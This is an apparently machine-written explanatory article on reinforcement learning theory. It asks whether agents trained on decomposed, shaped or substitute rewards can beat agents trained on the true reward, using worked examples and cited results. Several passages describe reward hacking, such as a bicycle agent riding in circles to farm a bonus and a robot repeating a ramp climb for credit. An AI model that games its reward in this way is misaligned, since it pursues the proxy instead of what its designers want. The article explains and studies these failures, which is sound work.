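# Can an Agent Trained on Decomposed Feedback Outperform One Trained on the True Reward?

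## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. The agent never receives the correct action to copy, as Bista explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and its choices determine which situations it later learns from. A poor policy can therefore gather poor data.

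Engineers normally train an agent on the reward they will judge it by, called the ground-truth reward or true reward. When the true reward arrives late or is hard to write down, they sometimes train on a substitute, called a proxy reward. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Latent Reward* that on certain simulated tasks, an agent trained on a proxy scored higher on the true reward than an agent trained on the true reward itself, although one would expect the proxy to lower the score. Their proxy was a form of decomposed feedback, which splits one overall score into parts. The question is how this can happen and how widely the result holds.

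### One job, three streams of reward

A delivery robot's job might take four steps. It collects a parcel (reward 2), climbs a ramp that drains its battery (−1), rides a lift (0) and hands the parcel over (4). One complete run is called an episode, and the rewards in this one add up to 5.

Three agents learn the job with the same algorithm but different feedback. The dense-truth agent receives each of the four numbers as it occurs. A reward given at every step, or nearly every step, is called a dense reward. The total-only agent receives only the total, 5, at the end, which is called an episodic reward. The learned-credit agent receives 1, 1, 1 and 2, which a separate model has estimated from the totals of many episodes. After training, each agent's score is the sum of the original rewards it collects.

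| Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Plain sum | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-truth | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4.02 |
| Total-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.65 |
| Learned-credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4.17 |

The last column needs some explanation. What an agent tries to maximise in training is the return: the sum of rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards counted for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

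G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄

With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by a tenth, so the 4 for handing over the parcel counts as 2.92 at the start of the job. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end and favours policies that reach their goal quickly. With discounting, three streams with the same total no longer have the same return.

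A value function gives the average return that a policy earns from a given situation onward. If every run of the robot's job goes the same way and γ is 1, the dense-truth agent's values at the start of the four steps are 5, 3, 4 and 4. Many algorithms learn estimates of these values and use them to judge an action before the episode ends. They rely on an identity called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. For the robot's first step, this gives 5 = 2 + 3.

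The total-only agent's values are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Its first three rewards are zero, so an algorithm that updates one step at a time must pass the final 5 back from the fourth step to the third, and so on, before its estimate for the first step is useful. The learned-credit agent's values are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and it receives a nonzero reward at every step.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a later reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They explain that it is hard because feedback comes late, is noisy and carries little information about its causes, so luck is difficult to tell from good decisions. Suppose the robot finds a flat route in place of the ramp on another run and earns 2, 0, 0 and 4. The dense-truth agent receives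 the higher reward at step two, where the improvement happened. The total-only agent receives a 6 instead of the earlier 5. If the robot also drove faster and took a different lift on that run, the total-only agent can't tell from the 6 which of the changes helped.

The learned-credit agent's numbers come from a technique called return decomposition. A model f assigns a credit to each situation s and action a, and training reduces the average squared gap between an episode's total R and the sum of its credits:

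(R − [f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + f(s₃, a₃) + f(s₄, a₄)])²

One episode gives one equation with four unknowns. The credits 1, 1, 1 and 2 add up to the total of 5, but so do the original rewards, and so would 5, 0, 0 and 0. Distinguishing these answers requires many varied episodes. In the example, the model wrongly credits the ramp climb with 1, when its true reward is −1. The learned-credit agent seems worse informed than the dense-truth agent, so a win for it would be surprising.

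### The puzzle stated exactly

Write J(π) for the average score of a policy π on the true reward r. The best policy, π*, is the one for which J(π*) is at least as large as J(π) for every other policy π. Such a policy always exists when the numbers of situations and actions are finite. Now let π_true be the policy that comes out of training on r, and π_proxy the policy that comes out of training on something else. Whatever the proxy was, J(π_proxy) cannot exceed J(π*). So if an experiment finds

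J(π_proxy) > J(π_true),

it follows that J(π_true) < J(π*). The agent trained on the true reward did not find the best policy for the true reward.

The argument also holds for agents with limited capacity. If a small neural network can represent only some policies, we can define π* as the best of those, and the same inequality holds among them. Training on a proxy can bring an agent closer to the highest achievable r than training on the true reward did, but it cannot raise that maximum. This leaves two explanations for any case where the proxy-trained agent does better.

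One is that training on r did not find the best policy, which is common. Methods that improve a policy by small steps along a gradient may settle at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better. Methods that learn values with neural networks may not converge. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls convergence to suboptimal policies a well-known issue in the field. Training time may also run out. And some agents are bounded, meaning their planning, memory, representation or training is too limited to find the best policy, however good the reward is.

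The other explanation is that the training objective differed from the score, even though both used r. The discount factor can easily cause this. Suppose the robot can also run a quick errand that earns 4.1 at step one and nothing in the remaining three steps. By the plain sum the parcel job is better, 5 against 4.1. But with γ = 0.9, the true rewards for the parcel job are worth only 4.02, so a dense-truth agent that trains flawlessly will run the errand. The learned-credit agent, if its credits for the errand are accurate, values the parcel job at 4.17 and chooses it. The total-only agent also chooses the parcel job, because the reward for either option arrives at the same late step and the discount shrinks both equally. Both agents beat the dense-truth agent on the plain sum, though no training run failed. Setting γ to 1 for the dense-truth agent would remove the gap.

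A reward function alone, then, does not determine what an agent is training for. For this reason, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the discount part of the objective, alongside the reward. It also separates the designer's goal from the signal the agent receives. The puzzle arises because the agent is scored against the designer's goal, but the signal that states that goal most faithfully may not be the easiest one to learn from.

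### What the proxy has to beat

"Better than training on the true reward" can refer to comparisons with different baselines. The strong claim is that the learned-credit agent outperforms the dense-truth baseline, an agent that gets accurate feedback at every step, with no delay or estimation error. If the same algorithm with the same settings does better on learned rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2 than on true rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4, something about the shape of the proxy must have helped.

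Beating the total-only agent is much less surprising. That agent also trains on true feedback, since 5 is the correct total, but it receives the feedback late and as a single number. Return decomposition is meant to fix this problem, and a win over the total-only agent shows that it does. The win does not show that the decomposed rewards are as good as the original ones, let alone better. Qu and colleagues ran both an agent trained on dense true rewards and one trained on episode totals, so the two results can be told apart.

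The bare outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right, so the robot gets 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. For the delivery robot this is not the true reward, because it ignores the battery and gives the agent no reason to prefer the flat route to the ramp. In other tasks, only the outcome is scored. If the robot's owner cared only about the share of parcels delivered, the 1 or 0 would be the ground truth and no dense version of it would exist. An agent trained on a proxy could then literally outperform one trained on the true reward, but the second agent would have received only one piece of feedback per episode. Sparse feedback is hard to learn from even when it is perfectly correct, so this comparison cannot test the strong claim, which is about a dense true reward.

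### What "outperform" can mean

Suppose the learned-credit agent reaches an average score of 5.5 after 4,000 episodes and stays there, while the dense-truth agent needs 10,000 episodes to reach that score. The learned-credit agent has learned faster. It also has the higher score at a fixed budget of 5,000 episodes, perhaps 5.5 against 4.2, but the two agents tie if both train for 20,000 episodes.

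The learned-credit agent could also reach a higher final score. For example, it might find the flat route and level off at 6, while the dense-truth agent always climbs the ramp and levels off at 5. More training of the same kind would not close that gap, because the dense-truth agent is stuck, whereas the first pair of curves shows only a delay. All of these results fit the inequality above, since an agent that has not finished learning has also fallen short of the best policy.

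Many experiments stop at a fixed budget, and an agent that leads at that point may have learned faster, with a lead that would later disappear, or may have reached a better final quality that would last. Faster learning is useful where each episode costs money or wears out a robot, but it is a weaker finding than "outperforms the true reward" suggests. A single pair of curves is also weak evidence, because results in reinforcement learning vary greatly from run to run. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* warns that this variation makes valid conclusions hard to draw even with good code.

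### Ways to split a score, and how a split can go wrong

So far the example has split the total of 5 by time, with one number per step. The true rewards are one such split, so the strong claim means that an agent learns better from some other split.

One can also split a score by component, or aspect of the task. The robot earns 6 for handling the parcel and loses 1 for the battery charge it uses. Bowling and colleagues give the similar example of an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. The components may add up to a single reward, or the learning algorithm may learn a separate value for each.

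When several agents share a job, the feedback can be split by agent. If one robot collects the parcel and climbs the ramp, and a second rides the lift and makes the delivery, the first has contributed 1 and the second 4. Pignatelli and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from credit over time, because it concerns who produced the result rather than when. The different kinds of split can be combined. For example, Qu and colleagues' method scores several aspects of performance at each step and, in team tasks, does so for each agent.

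Every such proxy risks reward hacking, in which the proxy reward goes up while the true reward stagnates or falls. The faulty credit for the ramp could cause this if the robot can roll back down and climb again, because each extra climb adds 1 to the learned credits and takes 1 from the true score. After ten extra climbs, the credits add up to 15 and the true score is −5. A credit model that keeps learning would soon be trained on episodes with a true score of −5 and would lower its credit for climbing, while a frozen model would keep adding 1 for each extra climb.

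Skalse and colleagues formalise this by calling a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. They prove that almost every pair of rewards is hackable over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward ranks all policies as equal. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Typically, they write, both rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps climbing. The same training run could therefore show a gain at a small training budget and a loss at a larger one.

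*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that calling a pair hackable leaves open whether the policy that training actually produces does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties the definition more closely to practice. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy's behaviour. The danger is that optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy. The paper proposes penalising the agent for straying too far from the base policy's behaviour, which gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward. That bound is relative to the base policy, so it does not guarantee that the agent will match one trained on the true reward, which is a harder standard.

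## Theory of reward changes that keep the best policy

Almost every proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but engineers can deliberately build some of the exceptions. These proxies rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so perfect training on either reward leads to the same best policy, though the proxy may be much easier or harder to learn from. Other changes to the reward preserve the ranking only when the agent does not discount later rewards. If the agent does discount them, an agent trained on the changed reward can outperform one trained on the true reward, even if training works perfectly.

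### The shaping formula and its proof

Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide an agent. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward never changes the best policy. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

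r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

instead of the true reward r. The designer is free to choose any numbers for Φ, but the extra reward must be the discounted change in them. This is called potential-based shaping.

The proof is short. In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards add this much to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

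The sum telescopes. The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on, until only the first and last terms remain. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. In a task that never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

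The same argument works from any state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), which leaves the comparison between those actions unchanged. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides named after the original paper, that this holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the true one.

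The potential can be badly wrong without changing the best policy. For tasks with finite episodes, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives only one requirement, that every terminal state have a potential of zero. Suppose instead that a task has a goal worth 1 and an exit worth 0, and that the exit has a potential of 2. With γ = 0.9, taking the exit on the first step adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the return, so a perfectly trained agent would take it.

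Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a different bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment.

### A bonus that pays for riding in circles

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected the reward on one half of each circle and was not penalised on the other.

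In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves back and forth along a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move, raising it to 2. Moving back still gives −1, so one move forward and one back give 1 in total. The agent can repeat these two moves forever and collect more than the 100 at the goal.

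If the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next, the agent gets the same bonus for moving forward but loses 3 for moving back. The total reward for the round trip is then 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without any bonus. Individual steps in a loop can still earn a positive extra reward, as Bahrpeyma notes, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

Giving each bonus only once also stops the farming, but it can still change the best policy. If a detour lowers the bicycle's true reward by 2 and passes a landmark with a one-time bonus of 3, the agent will take the detour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about milestone bonuses, and adds that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish.

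### A corridor where one step of look-ahead is enough

A useful proxy must keep the best policy and also make it easier to find. An example is a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4, where the agent can step left or right. Stepping left from state 0 leaves it in place. Entering state 4 earns 1 and ends the episode. All other steps earn 0, and γ is 0.9.

The optimal value of a state is the return that the best policy earns from there. It is 1 in state 3, 0.9 in state 2, 0.81 in state 1 and 0.729 in state 0. Suppose the designer uses these values as the potential, with 0 for the final state. From state 1, the two possible steps then earn

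right: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0

left: 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154

A mistaken step left delays the goal by two steps, which cuts the achievable return from 0.81 to about 0.656. The loss of 0.154 is the whole of that reduction.

| State | Potential | True reward, left | True reward, right | Shaped reward, left | Shaped reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | −0.073 | 0 |
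| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.19 | 0 |

An agent that compares only the next rewards chooses correctly in every state when it trains on the shaped reward. With the true reward, it cannot tell whether left or right is better until it reaches state 3, and from state 0 it would have to plan four steps ahead to find the reward of 1. The true reward is accurate and the agent receives it at every step, but it is zero almost everywhere. So a bounded agent can do better when trained on the shaped reward, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

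A true reward that is informative at most steps can also mislead such an agent. Suppose the delivery robot can give up after collecting the parcel, the ramp is the only way forward, and γ is 1. Climbing earns −1 and giving up earns 0, so an agent that looks one step ahead gives up and never earns the 4 for delivery. The optimal values are 3 before the ramp and 4 after it. If these values are used as potentials, climbing earns −1 + 4 − 3 = 0 and giving up earns 0 + 0 − 3 = −3, so the agent climbs.

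Anyone who knows the optimal values already knows the best policy, so in practice designers have to guess the values. Klassen describes one of the original experiments, in which an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner with a penalty of 1 per move. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. A reasonable guess at a state's value is minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals reduced learning time substantially.

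*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) follows the same ideal. It describes a potential based on how likely an unfinished proof is to succeed, which would penalise the first wrong step at once. The true values are unknown, so the paper treats the formula as a model of good feedback and claims no guarantee from it.

### Moving reward in time

Unlike potential-based shaping, return decomposition replaces the original rewards with new ones that have the same total. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) defines two tasks as return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Two such tasks must have the same best policies, because the best policies are those with the highest expected return from the start.

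Moving reward within an episode produces a return-equivalent task if every episode's total stays the same and there is no discounting. The delivery robot's reward streams of 2, −1, 0, 4; 0, 0, 0, 5; and 1, 1, 1, 2 all total 5, so they meet this condition if the totals also match in every other episode. A learned credit model usually matches the totals only approximately, and then the theorem no longer applies exactly.

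Some ways of moving the reward help more than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. Each credit then equals the change in the expected total caused by that step. Suppose the robot takes the ramp, for a total of 5, as often as the flat route, for a total of 6. Before it chooses, the expected total is 5.5. Choosing the flat route raises this to 6, and choosing the ramp lowers it to 5. The optimal credits are therefore 5.5, 0.5, 0, 0 on the flat route and 5.5, −0.5, 0, 0 on the ramp.

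With these credits, the agent can judge its choice of route by averaging the reward it receives at that moment, without estimating what will happen later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, for the methods they analyse, an agent that learns from a delayed reward one step at a time may need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. A redistribution that is far from ideal still keeps the best policy, but the agent then has to estimate more of what will happen later.

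The ideal credits depend on the agent's current policy. If the robot started to take the flat route every time, the expected total before the choice would rise to 6, and the credit for the flat route would fall to 0. An algorithm that learns a redistribution therefore has to approximate a target that changes as the agent improves. The credits must also take the previous state and action into account, because in general a reward based on the current state and action alone is not enough.

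### A proxy that wins under perfect optimisation

RUDDER's learning algorithms assume γ = 1. With a lower γ, moving reward to an earlier or later step can change which policy is best, as in the delivery robot example.

Suppose an agent must choose once between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later. The score is the undiscounted total, so the second option is better. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 in training, the later reward is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 when the agent chooses. An agent trained on the true reward therefore picks the 1, and more training or computing power won't change that. If a proxy gives the 2 as soon as the agent chooses the second option, that option is worth 2, so an agent trained on the proxy picks it and scores 2 instead of 1.

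The gap depends on the discount and the delay. With γ = 0.9, the agent trained on the true reward chooses wrongly once the delay reaches seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 2 is still worth 1.81 after ten steps, so both agents choose correctly, and the true-reward agent errs only once the delay reaches 69 steps. If the score also used γ = 0.9, the agent trained on the proxy would be wrong instead, because at a ten-step delay it would take an option worth 0.70 over one worth 1.

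Potential-based shaping cannot produce this kind of win, because it preserves the ranking of policies at the discount the agent trains with, including any mistakes that the discount causes. A potential can bring the later reward forward, but only at its discounted value, so the agent would receive 0.70 at the moment of choice and still prefer the reward of 1. If a proxy of this form outperforms the true reward at the same discount, the difference must come from how the agent learns.

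Discounting can also introduce an error into the learning algorithm. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that should raise the return, but many versions leave out a factor that should shrink the updates from later steps. The resulting update is not the gradient of any function and can lead to a suboptimal policy. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that some combination of a substitute reward and a substitute discount makes the flawed update equal to the correct one. This requires a family of reward functions flexible enough to contain the right substitute, and training still has to find it. A proxy can therefore compensate for a defect in the algorithm as well as for a lack of feedback.

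### Theorems about learning speed

Shaping clearly helps an agent that looks one step ahead in the corridor. The size of its benefit to an ordinary learning algorithm is harder to establish and depends on the algorithm.

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns, one for each action in each state, and corrects an entry after every step. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives only the true reward, but its table starts out with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The shaped learner corrects its entry in proportion to

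r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. For the other learner, the potentials are already inside the table, so the same Φ terms appear in its correction. Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical corrections throughout training. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between entries in a state, which is true of most common methods.

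This weakens the claim that shaping beats the true reward, because in these conditions an agent trained on the true reward can match the shaped agent exactly if it starts with better estimates. The advantage comes from the designer's knowledge of the task, and changing the reward is only one way to supply that knowledge. The proof covers Q-learning with a table, and Wiewiora extends it to related methods, but it does not cover neural networks in general.

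Because of this equivalence, a potential that understates the value of promising states can greatly slow learning. If the starting estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal for the first time. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, polynomial time is enough, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates have not yet been lowered.

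Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved that for policy-gradient methods using the full return to the end of the episode, potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. The shaping terms again telescope, so they change the return from state s onward by −Φ(s) whatever the agent does there, and don't show which action was better. Shaping can make a difference in the many practical methods that replace part of that return with a learned value estimate.

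#### Rewards for one-way subgoals

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) studied bonuses for reaching subgoals in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*. They measured the computation needed to find a policy in rounds of value iteration, a planning method that updates the value of every state once per round. Each round carries a reward's influence one step further back. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, the number of rounds needed equals the number of steps from start to goal.

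If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, and the agent can visit each of them only once, the number of rounds falls to the longest gap between consecutive points on the route (the start, the subgoals and the goal). In the paper's example, it drops from 8 to 3. In the five-state corridor, a one-way gate with a bonus at state 2 would cut it from 4 to 2. The agent still finds the shortest path.

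Most tasks offer several routes with different subgoals. In these tasks, the saving remains if the reward at the goal is not too large compared with the bonuses, but the agent heads for the nearest subgoal and may miss the shortest path. The bonuses make the goal easier to reach but also change the best policy. These theorems all assume a deterministic environment, equal bonuses, and values that start at zero.

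The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can return to a subgoal. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the goal has a reward of 10 and a state the agent can revisit has a reward of 100. With γ = 0.9, the agent stays at that state forever.

They also trained a Q-learning agent on a small Pacman game, in which it has to eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and -10 for losing. Some versions added a reward for each pellet, which the agent can eat only once, and one version also added a reward for each step the agent survived.

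| Training reward | Games won after 1,000 training episodes | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| Plus 1 per pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| Plus 10 per pellet | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Plus 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

After 1,000 episodes, the pellet rewards seem to determine whether the agent succeeds. After 2,500, they add about two percentage points, so nearly all of their benefit was faster learning. The survival reward hurt performance through the end of training because the agent focused on dodging the ghost and neglected the food.

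#### Using a hint to rule out states

An agent with no prior knowledge may have to explore every part of its environment. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proved that a rough guess at the optimal values can reduce this exploration. The paper measures this with regret, the gap between the best policy's score and the agent's score, summed over all training episodes.

They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a temporary bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. Their version receives a guess Ṽ(s) of each state's value and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than βṼ(s). It scales the exploration bonuses with the guess and caps its value estimates at βṼ(s). If even the capped estimate for an action is clearly below what the agent can achieve with other actions, the agent soon stops choosing it, and so stops visiting any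 state it can reach only through such actions.

The main term of the regret bound is proportional to

H · β · Ṽmax · √(N · A · T),

leaving out a logarithmic factor. H is the length of an episode, Ṽmax the largest guess, N the number of states that the hint fails to rule out, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The standard bound has all the states in place of N, and a second factor of H in place of βṼmax. If the hint rules out half of the states, this term falls by about 29% from that change alone. A loose hint is expensive, since doubling β doubles the term and also makes it harder to rule anything out.

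In simulated mazes, hints gave the largest gains where the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. The gains were much smaller in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Moderate errors in the hint did little harm, but a very large β slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

This is some of the most direct theoretical support for the claim that an agent with extra guidance can learn faster than one with only the true reward, because both versions of the algorithm have access to the true reward function. But the hint acts through the exploration bonuses and the cap, not through the reward, so the theorem does not show that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward would have the same effect. The analysis also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a finite set of states and a fixed episode length.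 Because the algorithm keeps the true reward as its objective, the advantage is again faster learning.

The reward horizon, which Bahrpeyma says Laud and DeJong introduced in 2003, comes closer to explaining why dense feedback helps. It is the number of decisions an agent makes after an action before a reward gives it useful information about that action. If the horizon is short, learning time can depend on the size of a critical region of the task instead of the size of the whole task. A dense reward can still have a long horizon. For example, a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense, but Gupta, Chandak and colleagues point out that it gives the agent no indication of where the goal is.

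### Potentials that mislead or keep changing

In the corridor, a reversed potential can mislead an agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead. Let Φ be 1 in state 0, 0.9 in state 1, 0.81 in state 2 and 0.729 in state 3. From state 1, a step left now earns 0 and a step right earns −0.171. An agent that looks one step ahead goes to state 0 and stays there. An agent that plans all the way to the goal still goes right, since from state 0 that path has a shaped return of −0.271, against −1 for staying forever. Both agents train on a reward that is guaranteed to keep the best policy, but only the second follows that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states more generally, without proof, that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful states.

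One remedy is to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the potential as it was when the agent left one state and as it was when the agent arrived at the next, because the sum still telescopes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this result to refine a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma warns of problems for the many agents that store old steps and learn from them again later. If the software recalculates only the arrival potential of a stored step, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. Recalculating both potentials restores the formula, but the agent then faces a new learning problem each time the potential changes. And if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the theorem does not establish that the original task keeps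 its best policy.

The 2025 results in Bahrpeyma's review mostly widen the range of bonuses that are safe to use. Lidayan and colleagues studied potentials that depend on the agent's entire history, which include many rewards for curiosity. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the shaped policy's true return eventually comes and stays within any given margin of the best, however small. The theorem does not say how long this takes. Forbes and colleagues instead correct each bonus using the agent's value estimates, and they assume that the algorithm settles on stable policies. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, their method kept the benefit of a curiosity bonus, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploration without shaping.

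The theory leaves out some effects of neural networks. Adding the same constant to every potential should ideally make no difference, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping rewards. The clearer advantage of potential-based shaping was that the results depended much less on the size of the shaping rewards.

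## Experiments with deliberately limited agents

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, whatever agent learns from it. Around 2010, researchers based mainly at the University of Michigan instead fitted the reward to the agent. They built agents with known weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning or poor observation, and searched for the reward that best made up for each weakness. Some of these rewards changed which policy was best. Even so, agents that pursued them collected far more true reward than otherwise identical agents that pursued the true reward.

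### The optimal reward problem

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues start with the puzzle of why hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Evolution favours reproductive success, but an animal learns from more immediate signals such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Singh and colleagues treat evolution as a designer that chooses these signals. The best signals are those that lead a learning animal to reproduce most, and they need not resemble reproduction.

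An engineer has the same choice. Let J(π) again be the score of a policy on the designer's reward r, and let π_R be the behaviour an agent produces when it pursues some reward R. The optimal reward problem is to find

R* = arg max J(π_R), over all R in a set of candidates,

which means the candidate that leads this particular agent to the highest score on r. The solution depends on the agent as well as the task, because two agents can respond differently to the same reward.

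If r is one of the candidates, R* cannot do worse than r. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, notes that this holds even if the agent and the designer add up rewards differently, for example with different discounts. But the guarantee applies only to the exact optimum, which a search that estimates scores from a limited number of runs may miss.

One of Sorg's examples shows how much the best substitute can differ from the designer's reward. An agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm scores 0.04 and eating a fish scores 1, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm to the pond without eating it. The agent learns by Q-learning and has a fixed lifetime. With the designer's reward, it switches from worms to fish only when its lifetime is at least about 40,000 steps, compared with 26,000 for the best substitute.

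For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best substitute reward function rewards eating worms and punishes eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. The agent could learn to fish in that time but would have too little time left to benefit from it. For longer lifetimes, the substitute punishes eating worms, which stops the agent from eating its bait. Adding a constant to every reward affects how a Q-learning agent explores, so Sorg also tuned the baseline by adding the best constant to the designer's rewards. The substitute still did better at every lifetime he tested.

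### Six types of agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the choice of reward from the choice of everything else about an agent, such as its planning depth, memory and learning rate. They call these other choices the agent's parameters. Combining two kinds of reward with three ways of choosing the parameters gives six types of agent:

| | Parameters the designer normally uses | Best parameters within the available resources | Best parameters with no limits |
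|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best substitute reward | D | E | F |

The definitions alone give an ordering of their scores on the designer's reward:

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F

A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F

B ≤ E

Each step right or down in the table adds options without removing any, so the best score cannot fall. The definitions do not determine whether B or D is better, that is, whether a designer gains more from tuning the parameters or the reward.

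Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E is strictly better than B for many environments and many kinds of limit. If so, a designer who has already chosen the best parameters possible within the agent's limits would still gain by changing the reward. Finding B and E is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with D. If D does better, a different reward helps an agent with those particular parameters. The comparison does not show how much of the gap the designer could have closed by improving the parameters and keeping the true reward.

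### A planner that cannot see far enough

In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average reward per step.

The agent sees its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry. It learns a model of the grid by counting what follows each action. Before each move, it uses the model to plan d steps ahead and picks the action with the highest predicted reward, choosing at random if several are equal. It never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead. If an agent plans three steps ahead and the worm is seven steps away, it predicts zero reward for every action and so moves at random.

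The substitute reward adds a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently:

R = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

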